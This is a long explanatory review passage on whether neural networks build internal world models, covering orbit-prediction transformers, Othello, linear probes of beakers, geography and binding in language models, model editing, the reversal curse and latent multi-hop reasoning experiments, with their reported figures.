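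In a smaller test, the researchers gave three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. All three had presumably read Newton's law many times, so their difficulty was recognising that it applied.

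### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed, starting with its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The vectors for these tokens start out random, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001 and far from bin 6,000.

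The network had learned only a rough map of space. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the released network's token vectors with a weighted sum, they got an R² of about 0.86. In this representation, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network without a good map of space can't compute the force reliably, because the force depends on distance.

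They measured how the map depends on the number of bins, *V*, and the number of training tokens, *D*, in small networks that predicted a simple oscillation:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall from a perfect map about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data cuts it by a little more than half. Using fewer bins therefore reduces the shortfall a lot, but very wide bins make the predictions imprecise.

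Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when a network continues from its own predictions, often until the planet crashes into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong input. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

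But the improved network still didn't represent Newton's forces precisely. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9. They recovered properties of the elliptical orbit, such as its length, width and orientation, much more accurately, with an R² of about 0.998. The network seemed to predict as Kepler might have, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

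The results were reversed when the researchers let the network see only the two latest positions. The R² was now about 0.999 for the force but only about 0.9 for the ellipse. They chose two positions because Newton's theory needs no more than that to predict the next one:

**r**ₙ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₙ − **r**ₙ₋₁ + **a**ₙ(Δ*t*)²

The terms 2**r**ₙ − **r**ₙ₋₁ continue the planet's latest movement in a straight line. The last term, in which **a**ₙ is the acceleration due to gravity and Δ*t* is the time between observations, bends the path towards the sun. A network given too little of the orbit to fit an ellipse has to compute this acceleration.

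The network with the long context made better predictions than the one with the short context, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lower prediction error would therefore mean choosing Kepler's model over Newton's. Kepler's model is not exactly wrong here, since the simulated orbits are ellipses, but it would become wrong if a second star passed by. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's model would do better in such unfamiliar cases.

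Their experiment was also easier than the original. Every system had one planet, and the strength of the sun's pull was always the same. In the original data, the star's mass varied, so a network would need at least three positions to estimate the pull from how much the planet's path bends. The two-position network therefore would not completely fix the original experiment.

### A limit of prediction or of one design?

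The reply shows that a transformer trained only to predict the next position can represent the force almost perfectly, so the original failure doesn't establish a general limit on what networks can learn from prediction. Vafa and his co-authors hadn't claimed that such a representation was impossible, and they had described building assumptions from physics into a network as promising.

However, the repair relied on already knowing Newton's laws. Without them, people would have had little reason to restrict the network to two positions, especially as this made its predictions worse. They also wouldn't have known to probe for forces. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and say that a network acting as a physicist on its own would need another way to find and state the law.

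Such choices may still matter even with more data and larger networks. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compares five designs on eight kinds of physical process, including under conditions unlike those in training. Larger networks, earlier training and more complex data helped in some cases but didn't give reliable results across all of them.

### Does a failure to transfer prove that no model was there?

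The inductive bias probe changes the network it is meant to examine. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, so it could destroy a world model that was there before. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment to find out whether this had happened. They compared fine-tuning with a linear probe that left the network's weights fixed, and tested each on 50 sets of orbits from outside the range of the training data:

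| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

Much of the information about the force was therefore readable before fine-tuning and had little effect on the predictions after it. Fine-tuning also weakened the representations of the planet's speed and distance from the star, but not of its mass. The researchers attribute this to the narrowness of the fine-tuning data. In their copy, every star had the same mass, while the original training data contained many different stars.

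This explanation fits the experiment on our own solar system, but not the one that produced the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues used thousands of systems with different stars for that one. An average error of 24.5 per cent is also far from Newton's law. Force isn't a linear function of position, so a probe on the raw coordinates was bound to do badly. An untrained network, like those in the Othello studies, would be a stricter comparison.

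Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network knew before the test. Internò and colleagues tested networks that were poor at predicting simulated supernovae. A linear probe on the unchanged network estimated the energy with an average error of 140 per cent. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18 per cent, apparently because the network learned about the energy during the test.

Othello gives another reason not to infer that a model is absent. Transformers trained on random games contain a representation of the board that researchers can read and edit, and editing it changes the predicted next move as expected. One of these transformers passed the compression test almost perfectly. But after fine-tuning, a transformer trained on the same number of games did no better than an untrained one at respecting state. A network can therefore use its board representation for one task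 without building on it when it learns another.

Transfer did not fail completely, either. When Vafa and colleagues trained the Othello transformer to predict which colour had more discs on the board, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer that started with random weights. Earlier training on games also helped every other model design on this task, and on two other tasks about how the discs were distributed.

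The failures still matter to anyone who wants to adapt such a network to a new task. If fine-tuning on forces gives nonsense, having most of the information in the original network is little help. But a probe on the unchanged network may still succeed, which would not be possible if the information had never been there.

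## What has been found inside models trained on ordinary text?

Othello-GPT had only a board game to represent, but ordinary text covers so many subjects that nobody can write down the full state of everything it describes. Researchers have therefore looked for representations of more limited things. Some look for the situation that the current text describes, such as where Ann's key is. Others look for lasting knowledge, such as where Lisbon is, which may become readable from the model's activations when it processes the city's name.

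### Beakers and chests

The year before the Othello-GPT paper, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for described situations in BART and T5, which are now very old models. Each has an encoder, which turns the whole input into vectors, and a decoder, which writes a continuation. Both had learned from large collections of ordinary text. The researchers then trained them further on two narrow kinds of text:

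- *Alchemy* lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions, written by people, to pour, drain or mix the coloured liquids.
- *TextWorld* consists of transcripts from a text adventure game in which a player opens chests, picks up keys and so on.

These texts leave many consequences unstated. If a chest contains only a key and the player takes the key, the chest is now empty, but no sentence mentions this.

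A linear probe classified one statement at a time, such as "the chest is empty", as true or false from the activations at the words for the object. In TextWorld it could also label a statement "unknown", because the player may not have explored every room. The table gives the percentage of objects for which the probe classified every statement correctly, and the percentage of whole situations for which it made no mistakes. For the two untrained or partly trained networks, the table gives the best result from several designs.

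| Basis of the prediction | Alchemy, objects | Alchemy, situations | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with both kinds of training | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5 with ordinary text only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Network with narrow training only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
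| Most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Most of the advantage comes from training on ordinary text, since the probe did almost as well on single objects without the narrow training. But the Alchemy result is modest, because assuming nobody touched the beakers already scores 62.7 per cent, and the probe got everything right in only one situation in seven.

In Alchemy, a beaker's final contents were easiest to read from the encoder's representation of the words that first introduced it, even though those words describe its *initial* contents. This is possible because the encoder lets early words attend to later ones. Andreas points out that today's purely left-to-right models can't do this. In TextWorld, the information was less local, and the probe did only 1 to 3 percentage points worse when it read an object's state from the words for a different object.

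To test whether the models used this information, Belinda Li and colleagues took two texts about the same beakers, one ending with the first beaker being emptied and the other with the second. They copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. The result should represent both beakers as empty, a combination no actual text had produced. T5 then wrote an instruction that made sense with both beakers empty 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two original texts. BART did so 57.7 per cent of the time after the edit, compared with 20.4 and 16.1 per cent without it.

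So the models did use the information the probe could read, though not reliably. Andreas has since suggested that these world models are probably quite simple. The activations for each object would store the latest text about it and what that text implies. The lines in Ann's table do roughly the same thing, which is less than a simulator does.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested models on Alchemy by their predictions instead of by probes, and its results were contrary to the more favourable ones of the 2021 study. Adding the true state to the training text significantly improved predictions of both the state and the text. This suggests that the models had not been making full use of the state, whether because they represented it badly or because they used it inconsistently.

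### A map of the world

Other early studies were about lasting knowledge. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared models' representations of colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people, and found the two partly matched. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed models what a word like "left" means in a small grid drawn in text, then tested them on related words like "right". Smaller models did poorly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, sometimes succeeded.

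Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map. They ran the names of places, people and works through Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activations at the end of each name. The table gives R² on names the probes had not seen, where 0 means no better than always guessing the average:

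| Predicted fact | Number of names | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | Llama-2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of a newspaper headline | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

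Nonlinear probes did little or no better. The probes' accuracy rose over roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that the probe might have learned the geography itself instead of reading it from the network. If the network had a separate feature for each country but no information about where the countries are, the probe could still learn France's coordinates from the French places in its training data and assign them to every other place with the "France" feature. The probe's predictions would look like a map, even though the network represented only which country each place is in.

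To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left all the places in one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true location than it put the place itself. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had seen no places in the country. When they left out boroughs of New York instead, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the network represents space, and note that it doesn't rule out features that encode which larger region a place belongs to.

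Gurnee and Tegmark also changed individual neurons. One neuron in the smallest model tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they set its value while the model completed sentences of the form "was written in 19…", the predicted decade changed. Setting another neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting words like "Europe" after a phrase such as "one of the oldest cities in". The model therefore uses some information about time and place, but these edits don't show that it uses most of the map. They claim to have found ingredients of a world model, not a model of how the world changes.

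### Is the map just word association?

Places in the same region tend to appear in text with similar words, so Kenneth Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that Llama-2's map is learned, in their sense of the word, and not simply passed on from the data.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the objection on the same places and historical figures. He used static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. To represent a name, he averaged the vectors of its words and ignored their order. He also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish different people and places with the same name. The same type of linear probe gave these results on the names that have an article vector:

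| Representation | Latitude, R² | Longitude, R² | Median error (km) | Year of death, R² | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged word vectors | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Static article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors have an advantage, because Llama-2 has to identify the person or place from the name alone. But they show that much of the result doesn't require a network that processes text. Barenholtz found some associations that a probe could use. For example, the vectors of places farther east were closer to words with British spellings, such as "organising", and those of places farther west were closer to the names of American universities.

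A probe can also get a high R² without distinguishing between places in the same country. Guessing the average location for each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data, every representation gave worse predictions than guessing the average of the true coordinates.

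Another of his tests gives more support to the idea of a map. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country, and trained a new probe on the rest. Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.55 and true longitude at 0.53. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore seems to have some information about where places are within countries that these word vectors don't explain, though it is far from an accurate map. A richer record of word associations might explain more of it.

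Whether this map is "learned" depends partly on what we count as the input. A name by itself doesn't contain coordinates. The vector for the last token of a name, before any layer has processed it, gave an R² of only 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both in a later layer. The network clearly produces part of the map as it processes the name. But patterns in the training text may still determine the map's shape, as *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues. It reports similar shapes in word vectors and large language models: circles for cyclic time, curves for historical time and curved sheets for maps. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for such curved shapes in Llama-2 using Gurnee and Tegmark's data, with a probe that doesn't assume time or space lies along a straight line.

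A map learned from word statistics is still a map, just as one drawn from surveyors' measurements is, even though the measurements already contain the country's geography. The more serious problem is that a probe can succeed whether the network has a map it can use for new purposes or only a large set of associations with regions. A network can also begin with simple associations and go beyond them. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) followed networks as they learned from speech to children, with separate tokens for things in the surroundings and for the corresponding words. At first, the networks' success at linking the two depended on how often they occurred together, but later improvements no longer followed these counts.

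### Which fact belongs to whom?

Unlike the location of Lisbon, the location of Ann's key depends on the story. To represent a story, a model has to connect each thing with the right property or place, which researchers call binding. A network that represents "key", "hat", "kitchen" and "hall" doesn't represent the situation unless it also represents where each object is.

Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt studied how language models bind names to attributes in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2025). Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", their method extracts the names and occupations from the activations. It then matches them by comparing activations in a small set of directions, the binding subspace, where "Greg" resembles "nurse" more than "physicist". The result is a list of statements such as "Greg works as a nurse".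 Swapping the binding information for the two people tends to swap the occupations in the model's answers.

The probes were trained on simple templated sentences, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations with the same content. They were often still correct when the model answered wrongly, for example because the researchers had inserted an instruction to answer falsely or because the model relied on a gender stereotype. In such cases, the model represents the situation correctly but doesn't use that representation for its answer. The method only covers a fixed list of names and properties, so it can't extract everything in an ordinary story.

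*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Nikhil Prakash and co-authors, explains how a Llama-3 model with 70 billion weights uses binding to answer questions about what characters believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Bob believes is in the bottle, the model works roughly as follows:

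1. As it reads the story, it marks each character, container and drink with an ordering ID, a pattern of activations that indicates whether it is the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "beer", it brings together the IDs of Bob and the bottle. This binds the drink to both of them.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model retrieves their IDs. Attention finds the place in the story where both IDs occur together, and copies the *drink's* ID from there to the end of the question. At this point, the model has found "the first drink" but not the word "beer".
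4. Attention uses the drink's ID to look back once more, copies the word "beer" itself, and the model gives that as its answer.

The researchers tested this by copying activations from one story into another. When they changed the drink's ID after step 3, the model answered with the other drink in the same story, but when they copied in later layers, after step 4, it answered with the drink from the story they had copied from. This is good evidence that the model first finds a position and then the word. When the story says that one character can see the other, the model adds another ID for this relation and uses it to update what the observer believes.

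The procedure works like looking up an entry in a table that the model builds as it reads and spreads over the words of the story. Its parts aren't specific to beer or bottles, so it can work for many stories. But the experiments used short stories with a fixed form, and ordering IDs alone wouldn't be enough to handle every complication in a novel.

### Combining facts and changes

A model can also combine information in the current text with facts it learned in training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the researchers found features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) for Texas, which the sentence hadn't named.

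When researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This shows that the model used the state as an intermediate step rather than simply recalling a memorised answer to the whole question. The tracing also showed a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The researchers traced these routes using a more readable replacement for parts of the model, and this replacement only approximates the model's calculations.

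Ann's key may also move many times. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), by Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas, examined how transformers handle long series of changes, using permutations (reorderings) of a few objects. An example is the game where someone swaps three cups and the player has to say which one hides the ball. As with moves in Othello, a transformer has too few layers to follow a long game one swap at a time.

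The researchers found that the networks could instead combine swaps in groups. With eight swaps, a network can work out the combined effect of each consecutive pair, then combine these four results into two, and the two into one. This takes three rounds instead of eight, and the network uses the ball's starting position only at the end. As a shortcut, some networks also tracked whether the total rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. This rules out half of the possible arrangements, and the networks used the grouping method to choose among the rest.

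The researchers identified these methods by training probes and copying activations between sequences, then checking at which layers the copies changed the answer. Networks that used only the grouping method usually learned faster and did better on longer sequences. These results show how a transformer can represent changes without updating a table line by line. But the researchers trained all the networks specifically on permutations, including those that started as models trained on ordinary text, so we can't infer that a chatbot reads a story the same way.

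### Edits that don't spread

If a model kept all its knowledge in one connected world model, changing one fact should also change what follows from it. In his lecture, Andreas describes edits to GPT-J, an older language model, in which researchers changed the activations for the name of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They subtracted the vector for working at Google and added the one for working at Apple, and GPT-J then described him as working for Apple. Without the edit, GPT-J called him the head of Google even after a sentence saying that he works for Apple.

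But the edit didn't change the representation of Google. Andreas says that if someone asked who runs Google without mentioning Pichai, the model would still name him. Methods that change a model's weights could in principle make such changes consistent everywhere, but Andreas says they don't in practice.

When the researchers changed "fork" to mean something used for chopping wood, the model also became more likely to treat a fork as dangerous and as having a handle. Those changes are reasonable, but the edit also strengthened an association that seemed to belong to trees. The edit appears to have spread between features that often occur together, whether or not they make sense for a tool.

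Andreas also warns against assuming that a linear probe finds everything a model knows. His group approximated the model's calculations with a linear function for each of many relations. This worked well for some relations, such as the largest city in a country, and badly for others, such as the head of a company, even though models often name company heads correctly. A probe can also find the correct answer to a question when the model gives the wrong one, or give a very uncertain result when the model is confidently wrong.

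### Small changes in a conversation

If a model keeps track of a situation, its answers should reflect small changes in wording that change the facts. *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested this with yes-or-no questions about conversations. In one example, a speaker who is asked about oranges in the garage says that they left the watermelons there. In the altered version, the speaker says that they left the oranges there. Other changes involve negation, quantities, or words such as "all" and "or". Only some of the changes affect the correct answer.

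The researchers tested ten models and counted a question as robustly correct only if the model answered it correctly for the original conversation and all its altered versions. On the 500 examples they wrote by hand, these were some of the results:

| Model | Original conversations (%) | Altered conversations (%) | Robustly correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 42.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 78.6 | 74.1 | 49.0 |
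| Llama-3.1, 8 billion weights | 74.5 | 72.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion weights | 54.1 | 53.2 | 20.4 |

No model did better than 49 per cent on the strict measure. But the models did nearly as well on the altered conversations as on the originals, so the changes caused few additional errors. A model that got 73 per cent of answers right, and whose mistakes were independent of one another, would answer an original and its four altered versions all five correctly only about 21 per cent of the time. The low scores therefore show that the models make many mistakes, not that small changes in wording especially confuse them.

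Some of these mistakes have little to do with tracking objects. The smaller of the two Llama models nearly always answered "no", so it got 98.7 per cent of the questions right when the correct answer was "no", but only 17.0 per cent when it was "yes". Some questions also depend on conventions of conversation. If someone says that "some" of the grapefruits are in the playroom, the benchmark's answers are based on the reading "not all", although the sentence would also be literally true if all of them were there.

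Vashistha and colleagues also paused 15 of the conversations at various points to ask simpler questions about the people and objects in them. GPT-3.5 answered 86.0 per cent correctly and the larger Llama model 85.2 per cent, while the smallest models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that the better models could keep track of most of the details but had trouble with more complicated questions about them.

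The researchers switched off the feed-forward step in one layer of Phi-3.5-mini at a time. Answers got worse when they did this in layer 2, 9 or 16, but better when they did it in any of seven other layers, which they suspect contribute misleading shortcuts. They also copied activations from an altered conversation into the original. In one example, using a further trained version of the model, this had little effect up to layer 16 but sharply raised the probability of the altered conversation's answer at layer 17. The information that decides the answer is therefore in the activations, but other parts of the network can interfere with it.

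The study shows that a model can represent much of a conversation and still be unreliable when it has to use what it represents. The models it tested are all small or old by current standards, so it doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

### One world model or many?

The evidence fits many local world models better than a single comprehensive one. The beaker probes show that T5 represented the contents of beakers, but not that it would represent a court case in the same way. For that reason, Kenneth Li and colleagues cite the study as an example of a local world model. The edit to Pichai's name shows that a model can hold even two facts about the same relationship separately, depending on which name the text mentions.

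However, these local models may still be related. The ordering IDs in Llama-3 can bind Bob to a bottle or Ann to a box, so the same learned procedure may build a new model for each story. The weights can also supply lasting facts when they are relevant to the text, as Claude's did with Texas. For Ann's story, the language model would combine a temporary record of the key, the box and the rooms with general knowledge about what happens to things in boxes. The record would need to last only while the story is in the input, and it could leave out anything irrelevant to the story.

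## Can language models draw new consequences from facts without writing down steps?

When a language model reads Ann's story, it gets the fact that the key is in the box from its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Other facts, such as the capital of Texas, are only in its weights. The model may have to answer at once, so that all the work takes place in its activations, or it may first write out steps, often called a chain of thought, and then read them like any other text.

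The hardest test for an implicit world model is a question that depends on a fact learned in training and must be answered without writing down steps, because the model then has neither the fact nor any reasoning in writing to work from. If using knowledge requires an explicit representation, the model should be able to repeat the fact but not draw new consequences from it.

### The reversal curse

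Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, made up facts about celebrities who don't exist, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that always gave the name first and 30 that always gave the description first. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Every fact came in many different wordings. The researchers then asked about the first two groups in new wordings. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers from the largest model:

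| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

After training on sentences that put Daphne Barrington's name before her description as the director of "A Journey Through Time", the model could often say who she was, but it couldn't say who directed "A Journey Through Time". When asked, it gave her name no higher probability than the name of another invented celebrity. Training a smaller version of GPT-3 on more facts and more wordings made no difference.

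When the prompt contained the fact and three worked examples, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed the fact correctly 97 to 100 per cent of the time. So the models could make the inference, but not from a fact they had learned in training.

The test is fair only if the reversed statement follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inference. For instance, "Ann is a nurse" doesn't tell us who "the nurse" is in another story. To avoid this problem, Berglund and colleagues intended each description to fit only one person.

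The researchers also found signs of the reversal curse in real knowledge. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, which showed that it knew 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent's name and asked for the child, it named the child for only 33 per cent of these pairs, even with ten attempts at each. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order the training texts gave the names, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama models that had not been trained to avoid such questions also did much better at naming the parent than the child.

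Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation. When a network trains on a sentence that begins with "Daphne Barrington", training adjusts its weights to make the rest of the sentence more probable given her name, but not to make her name more probable given the rest. A procedure can search the second column of Ann's table for "box" and find the key, but a network has no comparable way to search its weights. People also find it harder to recall things like the alphabet backwards, though the researchers know of no human effect as stark as this one.

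### A hundred thousand invented lives

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested reversal and other uses of facts. They trained transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the transformers on questions about some of the people and tested them on questions about others, who had appeared only in the biographies.

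Even simple retrieval depended on how the biographies were written. A companion study in the same series (2023) varied the biographies by rewording and shuffling their sentences and replacing pronouns with full names. The networks answered 9.7 per cent of simple questions correctly with one biography per person, and over 96 per cent with five reworded and shuffled biographies per person.

Retrieval could still be patchy. A network that gave people's full birth dates correctly might fail to give just the year, which came last in the American date format. If the biographies always named the employer before the place of work, the network could give the two in that order but did far worse in reverse order.

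For harder questions, Allen-Zhu and Li used a network that was almost perfect at retrieving the facts involved. They asked whether someone was born in an even-numbered month, or which of two people was born in a later month. They also gave each of 100 degree subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked about those. Some networks trained only on direct answers. Others trained on a mixture in which half the examples first stated the relevant fact, such as "October". These are the percentages of correct answers after training on 50,000 people:

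| Question | Guessing | Trained on direct answers | Trained on the mixture, answering at once | Trained on the mixture, writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-numbered birth month? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Born in a later month? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Luckier degree subject? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

For the degree subjects, the network did far better when it wrote a word or two before the answer. Once it had written down the subjects, it used the scores almost perfectly, so the scores can't have been too difficult to learn. Practice at writing the facts hardly helped when the network had to answer immediately.

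Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can't *efficiently* draw new consequences from stored facts without writing down steps. The network did learn to classify months without writing them down, but with 10,000 people in the training data it was right only 75.9 per cent of the time, even though the rule covers just 12 months. When ranking 100 degree subjects, it did barely better than guessing, even after 2.5 million training examples.

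The networks failed almost completely at searching in reverse. Given every fact in a biography, they couldn't produce even the person's first name unless the training texts had put some of the facts before the name.

GPT-4 had similar problems. It knew 99 per cent of the birth dates in a set of Wikipedia biographies. But when it had to say immediately which of two people was born earlier, it was right 71.1 per cent of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3 per cent for those born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect the difference depends on how many relevant examples GPT-4 had seen. The dates in the second group are also closer together, so knowing roughly when someone was born helps less.

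Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next sentence 65.9 per cent of the time and the previous one 0.8 per cent of the time. But it could find the previous verse in the Bible by writing down the current verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This worked because verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in online texts, so GPT-4 had learned to recall the number from the verse and the verse from the number. Writing down the steps let it use these two associations instead of recalling the previous verse directly.

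### A city that no sentence names

The models discussed so far seem able to use a fact only in roughly the way the training text presented it. But *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) found cases where models learned something no training example stated.

In one experiment, researchers gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving its distance or direction from another city at least 2,000 kilometres away. One statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. When asked which city a name stood for, the model answered correctly 56 per cent of the time without writing any steps. When asked to choose a city's local food from a list whose other options came from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct food an average probability of 57 per cent.

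Similar training worked for other hidden facts:

- After seeing inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as *x* + 14, GPT-3.5 could often write a function's definition. It could also work out the input from the output, though it had seen them only in the other order.
- After seeing individual coin flips, models gave a bias of 0.8 a higher probability if their coin really had that bias than if its bias was 0.7. A statistician would need at least 122 flips to tell the two apart with 90 per cent confidence.
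- When two functions were mixed together without names, the model identified the pair more often than chance, but its performance was poor.

The functions seem to be an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model learned a simple rule that it could invert with skills it already had, whereas the link between Daphne Barrington and her work is arbitrary. The model was much worse at combining functions, beating the baseline by only 6 percentage points on questions that applied one learned function after another.

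Fine-tuning on the facts worked better for these tasks than putting them in the prompt. With up to 200 examples in the prompt and no written steps, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities or the coins' biases. The comparison is uneven, because fine-tuning used thousands of examples and the researchers chose tasks on which they expected fine-tuning to work. Still, it counts against the idea that a model can only repeat what it learned in training.

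The model probably succeeded partly because knowing the location of City 50337 helped it predict every distance, so training rewarded it for working out the location. Wentworth's regulator similarly stores whatever its possible tasks might require. The model also had only one new connection to learn, between the meaningless name and Paris. Once it had learned this, it could use everything it already knew about Paris.

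### Two facts in one pass

Some questions call for two facts, one after the other, but a model can answer correctly without combining them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" just because her name often appears near those words. The researchers therefore excluded questions where the name and the answer might have occurred together in training.

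Another way to rule out such shortcuts is to test models on invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models, including GPT-4o, learned invented facts through fine-tuning but failed to combine two of them without writing down steps. The models could succeed when one fact was invented and the other came from their ordinary training.

Newer models are much better at combining familiar facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium). The model has to recall that the atomic number is 37, then who won in 1937. He designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time.

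| Model | Two steps correct (%) | Three steps correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. Google provides no way to turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and he can't fully rule out that the model sometimes did hidden reasoning.

For Claude and Gemini, these figures come from prompts with a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the count, Gemini's scores were 46 and 18 per cent. The count contains no intermediate results, so it can't help the way writing "October" did. It may help by giving the network more positions at which to compute. Some of the benefit of writing before answering may therefore come from extra computation rather than the content of the text.

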